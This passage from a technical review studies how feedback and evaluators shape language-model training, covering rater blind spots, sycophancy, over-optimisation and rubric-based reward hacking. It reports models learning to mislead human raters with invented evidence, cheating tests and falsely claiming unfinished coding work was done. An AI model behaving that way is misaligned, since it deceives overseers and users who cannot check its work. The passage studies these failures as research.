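| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 84.0 | 87.7 |

In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven. Feedback on usefulness didn't carry over to alignment, although the other 95% of the training may already have provided any benefit such feedback can give.

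Alignment feedback seemed to carry over to capability. The model trained on all the traits scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the baseline, and 30.5% on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 23.4%. Perhaps traits such as acknowledging uncertainty and planning for failure also help with difficult technical work.

Some of the improvement in alignment came from the model refusing more often. It fully or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only requests that both models answered.

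Alignment doesn't look like a single trait that training can raise or lower as a whole. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between scores on different alignment evaluations was only about 0.1. A model that becomes more honest may not become more obedient to instructions.

The choice of principles also affects how far good behavior spreads. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The model also became safer in categories they had removed from the training data. They repeated this with four constitutions, based on duties, consequences, virtues and subordination to humans. The constitution that produced the safest model after broad training wasn't necessarily the one whose effects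 spread furthest after narrow training.

It is less clear how well good conduct survives later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. Good conduct held up better when Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, while another model's fell by 0.36. But the other model had not been through reinforcement learning at all, so the trait training may not explain the difference.

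### Training on several rewards at once

Because feedback carries over unevenly between capability and alignment, a developer may prefer to give direct feedback on both. Shen and colleagues designed a method that combines rewards a program can verify, such as those for correct mathematical answers, with rewards that require judgment.

They first train process reward models, which score partial responses. In mathematics, the target score for step $t$ of $n$ is an average, over several completions of the solution, of

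$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma^{\,n-t} z$$

where $r_t$ is the score for the step itself, $z$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a step that scores 1 and comes two steps before a correct answer gets 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. For engagement, a language model calibrated on human ratings judges several completions, and the step counts as good if most of them are engaging. Where a task has no clear steps, as with honesty in answers to general questions, a reward model trained on whole responses scores the partial ones.

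Shen and colleagues then train one policy with several output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. Each head learns from comparisons on its own criterion by direct preference optimisation. When the policy generates text, the developer can use one head or a weighted average of the heads, so she can change the balance between criteria without retraining.

They compared this with other methods on pairs of responses where one was more helpful and the other more honest:

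| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| One head, all comparisons pooled | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| One policy, separate objectives with fixed weights | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| One model per criterion, then merged | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Separate heads, averaged | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Pooling comparisons across criteria made the model perform far worse than the untrained model. If one comparison prefers response A for its helpfulness and another prefers B for its honesty, a model that can't tell the criteria apart fits both best by rating A and B equally. That explains why it would learn nothing from these pairs, but not why it became so much worse. The other methods all keep track of which criterion each comparison is about, and their results differ very little. Their advantage over pooling therefore comes mainly from labelling the comparisons by criterion, and much less from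 having separate heads.

When the two criteria don't conflict so directly, feedback on one can help with the other. In a separate experiment on general questions, Shen and colleagues left the policy unchanged and used an evaluator to choose each next part of a response. Choosing for helpfulness raised the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.41, and choosing for honesty raised it to 0.47. The helpfulness evaluator achieved 61% of the honesty gain that the honesty evaluator did. In the other direction, the honesty evaluator achieved 73% of the helpfulness gain.

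These figures probably overstate the carry-over. The scores for both criteria came from reward models, which may share a tendency to give higher scores to responses that are generally good. They also rated honesty from the text alone, so a response could have scored well even if it concealed what the model that wrote it took to be true.

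## What goes wrong when raters cannot check the outputs?

Raters who can't check an output usually give a verdict anyway, and the evaluator learns from the wrong verdicts as well as the right ones. The harm depends on how often raters are wrong and whether they are wrong about the same things.

### Random and shared errors

Suppose each of nine specialists picks the sounder of two experimental plans 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 90% of the time:

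$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

Now suppose that in 20% of the pairs, the worse plan looks better and has a flaw that every specialist misses, so they all choose it. In the other 80%, each specialist is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but no number of specialists can get more than 80% of the pairs right.

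| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One specialist is right | 70% | 70% |
| A majority of nine is right | 90% | 79.8% |
| A majority of 101 is right | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Two specialists agree | 58% | 82.5% |

Agreement between raters is a poor sign of accuracy, because the specialists with the blind spot agree with each other much more often than those without it.

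Random errors by raters do little lasting harm to an evaluator. If raters choose the better plan 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when that plan's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is smaller than it would be with perfect raters, but the ranking is still right. With enough comparisons, the evaluator can become more accurate than any of its raters. But when all the raters miss the same flaw, training teaches the evaluator to reward whatever made the flawed plan attractive, such as the polished writing in the two-feature example.

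Testing the evaluator on held-out ratings would hide the problem. An evaluator that reproduced the majority's choices would match a given specialist on 90% of new pairs, while one that always picked the sounder plan would match on only 70%. A developer who trusted this test would discard the better evaluator. To find what the raters miss, she needs some answers that don't depend on their judgment, such as results from plans whose experiments somebody has since run.

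### Raters with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long QuALITY passage and argued for its choice. In the other, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs for APPS problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

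Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences that users expressed on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

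Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before → after, % | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after, % |
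| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong outputs themselves had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed randomly between the two options.

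The raters put at least as much effort into checking the later outputs. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the later arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their invented evidence was more plausible. One rater gave a wrong answer's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. The later programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed a rater's first test.

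When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

More time would probably have prevented many of the raters' mistakes, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in QuALITY. The raters in this study lacked time more than ability, which is a milder problem than a developer faces with ambitious experimental plans. But more time isn't always enough, as the 2022 experiment on model-written summaries showed.

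Letting raters abstain is another remedy, but it works only if they can tell when they don't know. After RLHF, readers were more often fully confident in wrong answers. The programmers were more cautious and mostly moved to 75% confidence. Neither result is strong evidence about abstaining, because the payments discouraged it. A programmer who claimed full confidence earned \$9 if right and \$1 if wrong, while answering "unsure" earned \$2. Someone with a 50% chance of being right would expect \$5 from claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues warn that the stated confidence is not a true probability. A developer who wanted honest abstentions could pay \$4 for a right verdict, nothing for a wrong one and \$3 for "unsure". Raters would then expect to earn more by giving a verdict only if they were more than 75% sure.

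A developer might also use the model's activations, instead of its outputs, to detect mistakes. In an earlier study, a probe achieved an AUC of 0.993 at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when given a signal. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models, possibly because the activations of these small models often didn't encode that their programs were wrong.

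### A failed replication

The study became a standard example of ordinary training producing misleading models, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. They inspected the code and found that the question-answering policy saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. For the vast majority of questions, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to find the answer, so the policy could do little better than guess and then argue well. Neither reward model saw the passage, so they could judge only the argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

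They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a language model that could read the whole passage, showed the passage to the reward model too, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward, whereas it had fallen slightly in their rerun of the original code.

In their summary, they attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but another of their tests contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the choice of model or the written reasoning must also matter.

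The original team argue in a reply published with the critique that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This is a fair way to study an evaluator that can't check the outputs, but the results are much weaker evidence about standard practice, especially since the original paper mentions neither the shortened inputs nor the withheld passage.

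Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the more reliable part of the original study, although its reward came from two easy tests rather than from a model of human judgments. They don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

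### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy comes from raters' preference for answers that agree with them, a bias they share even when their opinions differ. If users are right 70% of the time and always prefer the answer that agrees with them, an evaluator that rewards agreement with the user will predict every rating, while one that rewards the correct answer will predict only 70% of them. Collecting ratings from people with different opinions doesn't help if each person rates answers to their own questions, because rewarding agreement with the user still predicts every rating.

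A developer can avoid this by having other people rate the answers without seeing the user's opinion. These raters will make mistakes too, but not systematically in the user's favour. Chandna and colleagues make a related distinction between feedback from hired raters and feedback from users. They say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

The experimental evidence is less direct. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found increased sycophancy in a model trained to be helpful, but its test of whether the model could mislead people used a prompt that explicitly instructed the model to deceive them. A 2024 study by Denison and colleagues used rewards designed to encourage behaviour such as flattery. Both studies show that training can produce sycophancy, but neither measures how often ordinary training leads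 people to accept false answers.

### Experts who disagree

Hiring experts is the obvious remedy when ordinary raters lack the skill to judge. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on mental health advice in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, they independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

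Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between responses. It is 1 if raters agree perfectly, and the study follows guidelines that classify values below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries (is the system clear about its limits?) | 0.087 | 0.223 |
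| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening (the most reliable factor) | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

By this formula, a developer would need 32 psychiatrists to raise the boundaries factor to 0.75, the guidelines' threshold for "excellent". This would give her a stable estimate of psychiatrists' average opinion, but that opinion could still be wrong.

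Raters disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about attention deficit disorder. Raters disagreed slightly more about hallucinations than about suicide, although the abstract puts suicide and self-harm first.

Interviews suggest that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave most harmless responses high scores. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and marked down answers that were safe but cold. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the system to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, while the first, who was satisfied with a referral to professional help, gave an average of 3.8.

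Averaging the scores hides these differences. An average score of 3 could mean that all three psychiatrists found a response mediocre, or that they scored it 4, 3 and 2 because they disagreed about what an AI system should do. An evaluator trained on the averages learns a compromise between the psychiatrists' standards, one that none of them holds and nobody chose. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice.

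The reliability figures probably overstate the problem for RLHF, however, because they count a difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist gives two responses 4 and 5, and another gives them 2 and 3, the scores disagree but both psychiatrists prefer the second response. A reward model trained on comparisons would get the same information from each. This applies less to the scores for boundaries, where one psychiatrist gave nearly every response the same score. The study also had only three raters, all trained in the United States. None of them scored a response twice, so some of what looks like a difference in clinical philosophy may be inconsistency in each rater's own scoring.

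More discussion might bring the scores closer together, but Jafari and colleagues worry that it would produce conformity instead of better judgment. As one of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." It takes months to learn whether a person seeks help or recovers, and the raters saw a single exchange.

Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor and averaging scores only where it is adequate. In their own data, the reliability of three raters' average score never reached 0.60, the lower limit of "good", so if "adequate" meant "good", no factor's scores could be averaged. Where reliability is too low, they suggest asking experts to state their standards before rating and keeping each expert's scores separate. A developer could then choose the standard that suits a particular use, such as a crisis hotline.

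They also suggest sending responses to a person for review when experts disagree strongly. This is sensible for contested cases, but it doesn't catch shared errors, because experts who all miss a flaw agree with each other. Feedback collected only where judgment is reliable can be very useful, as the experiments with easy training examples showed, but agreement alone can't identify those cases. The developer has to check some verdicts against outcomes, or restrict the feedback to questions that raters can answer by reading the output, such as whether a plan names a control condition.

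### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

A reviewer who is good at finding mistakes in human work may still miss those in a model's work. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this in AI-generated safety research, and most of them would apply to experimental plans too.

Their most important reason is that training on human approval selects for errors that people miss. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed plans and reviewers would catch half of them. If training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 45 of the 50 they would catch and none of the others, 55 flawed plans remain, and 50 of those would pass review. Training has reduced the number of flawed plans but raised the share that reviewers miss from 50% to 91%. Wen and colleagues' programming result gives this argument some experimental support. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, so models differ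 from them in degree.

Models may also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an AI agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Bowkis and colleagues made up this example, although they cite research showing that models can recognise authorship from subtle clues. Some unfamiliar mistakes would be obvious because no person would make them. To show that AI mistakes are harder to catch, the paper would need to compare how often reviewers catch human and AI mistakes in the same kind of work, which it doesn't do.

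Errors in AI-generated research may also be more correlated, because many agents share the same weights and training data. If ten papers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Similarly, if a developer has several copies of one model review a plan, the copies may all miss the same flaw. The paper does not measure how much sharing weights correlates research errors.

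The volume of AI-generated work is another concern, because more work contains more errors in total and reviewers may have to hurry. This is plausible given what is known about people who supervise automated systems. A developer could ask an agent to select the few most important papers for people to read, but would then depend on the agent's judgment of what is important.

Finally, future systems may rely on concepts or patterns that no person can follow. This argument is only about systems that don't yet exist. If it is right, more time and better experts would not be enough to check their outputs.

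Bowkis and colleagues consider improving human judgment by selecting and training the judges, designing interfaces that point them to the most important decisions, and using structured expert discussion. They expect these methods to fall short because human judgment is fundamentally limited, but they don't test any of them. Structured discussion should help when one expert has noticed a flaw that the others missed, but it can't help much when nobody has noticed it.

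### The figures on cheating and false claims

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to show that current models already make such errors. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

The 45% is the rate under Anthropic's default instructions. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post that reproduces the results, lists the same default rate for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rate fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. All the rates in the table are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition. With 40 attempts, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 15 points either way.

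Apollo Research measured the 29% when it tested the model before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the figure applies to a single task, on which GPT-5.4 lied in 7% of samples. GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests for covert action. The figure may also depend heavily on how the testers define a lie. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception reduced GPT-5's rate on the impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

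Both figures come only from impossible tasks, so they can't show how the rate changes with difficulty, although Bowkis and colleagues present them as the extreme case of a tendency to behave worse on harder tasks. The figures are also weak evidence that errors go unseen, because testers who know a task is impossible can easily recognise a claim of success as false. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures do show that these models sometimes present failed work as successful, which is dangerous when the reader can't check it.

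Everyday rates are much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the strongest version did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI staff. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. This count includes only behaviour that the checkers recognised, so the true rate could be higher if some invented results looked genuine.

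## What happens when a model is trained against an extended evaluator?

An evaluator can score a fixed set of outputs accurately and still fail when a policy trains on its scores, because training changes the outputs. Suppose an evaluator ranks experimental plans correctly except for one kind of flawed plan, which it scores above all the others. If 1% of the policy's plans have this flaw, the evaluator will look almost perfect when tested on a random sample of them. But if the policy writes 100 plans and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, the probability that this plan has the flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reinforcement learning also teaches the policy to write flawed plans more often, which raises this probability further.

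Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used language models to grade answers about medicine and science against rubrics, and compared the grades with those of a panel of three stronger models. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the criteria, and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each evaluator and, every 25 steps, examined the criteria that the evaluator had newly counted as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. The two evaluators' agreement with the panel differed by about nine points before training, but by the end of training the panel's rejection rates for them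 differed by more than 40 points.

Training against even the better evaluator didn't guarantee better answers. Judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things and, like any rubric, left out part of what makes an answer good.

### Where true quality peaks

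Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the evaluator's score but lowers true quality. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. To find where this begins, a researcher needs to know the true quality throughout training, which would take a great many human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons between pairs of outputs, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the original one.

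They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the true score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The starting policy scores 0. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both values depend on the method and the evaluator.

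For best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2$, with a true score of 1. The divergence for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the developer reaches the peak by choosing among about 148 outputs. If she chooses among 22,000, $d$ is 3 and the true score falls to 0.75, the same as if she had chosen among six. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

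Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger evaluators and more feedback reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, but they compared only two policy sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy without a separate reward model.

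Random errors in the evaluator can't explain the fall. If the evaluator's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then each point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

points of true quality. With equal variances, the policy gets half a point of quality for every point of score, which is wasteful but never harmful. For quality to fall, the evaluator's errors have to grow as the outputs change. Longer answers might always be better in the feedback, for example, so that the evaluator goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think that errors of this kind cause most of the fall.

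In their experiment, the stand-in for people was right by definition. They point out that a mismatch between what people choose and what they want is a second source of over-optimisation, which the experiment's curves leave out.

### Changing the rubric during training

The same curve appears when the evaluator is a current language model with a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Its score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A judge that was merely too strict would have given lower scores all along, but they would not have turned downwards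 while quality was rising. (The stronger judge's own errors may have changed as the answers did, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge.)

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric by satisfying a general criterion such as "well-organized" the same way every time, perhaps by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. Leaving out 50% raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores were about the same, and the science score still fell 16.4 points after its peak. Leaving criteria out slows over-optimisation, but it can't help with a flaw that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

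*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) presents OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria as the policy changes. It starts with a rubric people wrote for each prompt. At each training step, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier one. A language model, o3-mini, lists the differences the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that step. This can catch habits nobody anticipated, such as a response describing its own advice as "the most relevant", which sometimes fools an evaluator.

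Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why missing criteria matter. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which training would change the policy if it used every relevant criterion, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction in which the rubric pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \sum_{i \text{ missing}} |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a missing criterion and $C$ depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion tightens the bound. The proof assumes that quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the evaluator applies the stated ones correctly, and a bad new criterion would add an error of its own.

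They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fixed human-written rubrics and with OnlineRubrics. These are the results for the version that compares the policy with the one from the previous step:

| Benchmark | No further training, % | Fixed rubrics, % | OnlineRubrics, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, wins | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, wins adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, wins | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
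| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

The 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval falls to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. The other results are all modest gains. Comparing responses seems to help, since the AlpacaEval figure was only 48.1% when o3-mini saw one response at a time.

OnlineRubrics needs no new feedback from people, which makes it cheap but limits the criteria it can produce. It prompts o3-mini to compare two responses and base every new criterion on one of them, not on the model's own knowledge. If both responses are plans that lack a control condition, the comparison gives o3-mini no reason to add a criterion about controls.

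### How much feedback does training need?

With a fixed batch of feedback, the returns diminish very quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons when it moves a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point. The gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

The achievable gain is limited by the smaller of $K$ and roughly $\ln M$. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. If the feedback is the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

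Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best true score their evaluators could achieve followed the formula closely across that whole range. For the smallest evaluator, a curve proportional to $\ln M$ fit almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

But all of these comparisons were between responses from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if the developer divides training into $k$ rounds and trains a new evaluator on fresh feedback for each. If every round's evaluator is as good as the first, and the distances add up, the true score becomes

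$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$. With a single evaluator, the true score is about 1.2, down from a peak of 1.4. With four rounds, each covers a distance of 1 and adds 1 point, for a total of 4. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and it requires later evaluators to be as good as the first, which is hard to achieve.

### Going back to the expert

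*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested repeated feedback on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, similar to a short version of the forty-page plans. Stronger models stood in for human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each output it saw, then scored the output from 0 to 100. The evaluator was based on the same weaker model as the policy.

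The ceiling came from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The baseline evaluator had only the expert's grading instructions. The expert checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and Ye and Benton kept the last version before its score began to fall. The baseline recovered 8% of the performance gap for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points.

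The full method repeats four steps:

1. The expert critiques and scores some of the current policy's outputs.
2. The developer uses the critiques to improve the evaluator, by changing its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
3. The policy trains on the evaluator's scores.
4. When the expert's scores have clearly fallen, training stops and the developer returns to the first step. With prompted evaluators, the expert checked 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. Fine-tuned evaluators lasted longer, so Ye and Benton simply updated them every 250 to 800 steps.

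Ye and Benton compared three ways of improving the evaluator. For a rubric, the expert model read ten outputs, along with its own gradings and the evaluator's, and wrote instructions to correct the evaluator's mistakes. They generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. For few-shot prompting, they put complete examples of the expert's grading into the evaluator's prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained the evaluator to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

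| Evaluator | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert judgments used | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert judgments used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's instructions only | 8% | checks only | 39% | checks only |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | 1/50 | about 35% | 1/30 |
| Examples, the same for every task | little | — | little | — |
| Examples specific to each task | about 35% | about 1/30 | none | — |
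| Fine-tuning, small batches | about 80% | 1/20 | 100% | 1/10 |
| Fine-tuning, large batches | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | — |

The fractions compare each method with training directly on the expert's scores.

Rubrics helped with the stories, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. After the policy had trained against one rubric, a new rubric could no longer restore close agreement between the evaluator and the expert. For the plans, rubrics did no better than the plain instructions, perhaps because they added little to what Haiku 4.5 had already learned. The condition in Gao and colleagues' formula fails for prompted evaluators because later evaluators are worse than the first. It comes much closer to holding for fine-tuned evaluators.

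Only ten critiques went into each rubric. Most of the roughly 3,000 expert judgments in the story experiment were used to choose between rubrics and decide when to stop training. A stopping signal that needed fewer judgments would therefore help a lot, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable the same answers are under the policy without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

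### Why written feedback outlasted scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story evaluator on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the large-batch version. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the evaluator's agreement with the expert on the current stories, but that agreement soon collapsed as the policy changed.

If the evaluator sees only that a story got 62, it can attribute the score to the story's clichés, its length or its choice of names, just as the judged pairs in the two-feature example determined only the sum of two weights. A critique that objects to a clichéd ending rules out many of these explanations. The evaluator also learns to look for clichés before it scores, so it may notice one that appeared in none of the feedback. Ye and Benton's evaluator also did as well with critiques alone as with critiques and scores,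 which supports this explanation.

The comparison is weakened, though, because the score-only evaluator also had to give a number immediately, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of the difference may therefore come from reasoning at the time of scoring. Testing an evaluator that writes out its reasoning but learns only from scores would separate this effect from the effect of what the evaluator learned from.

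Another of their experiments shows that an evaluator's agreement with the expert at the start of training can be a poor guide to how well training against it will work. They took the evaluators from the first three rounds of fine-tuning and trained a new story policy from scratch against each. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to those of the untrained policy. But only training against the evaluators from the second and third rounds, which had learned from critiques of a partly trained policy's stories, recovered the full gap. Some few-shot prompts also agreed well with the expert at first but failed sooner than rubrics did.

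### Scarce feedback and unreliable feedback

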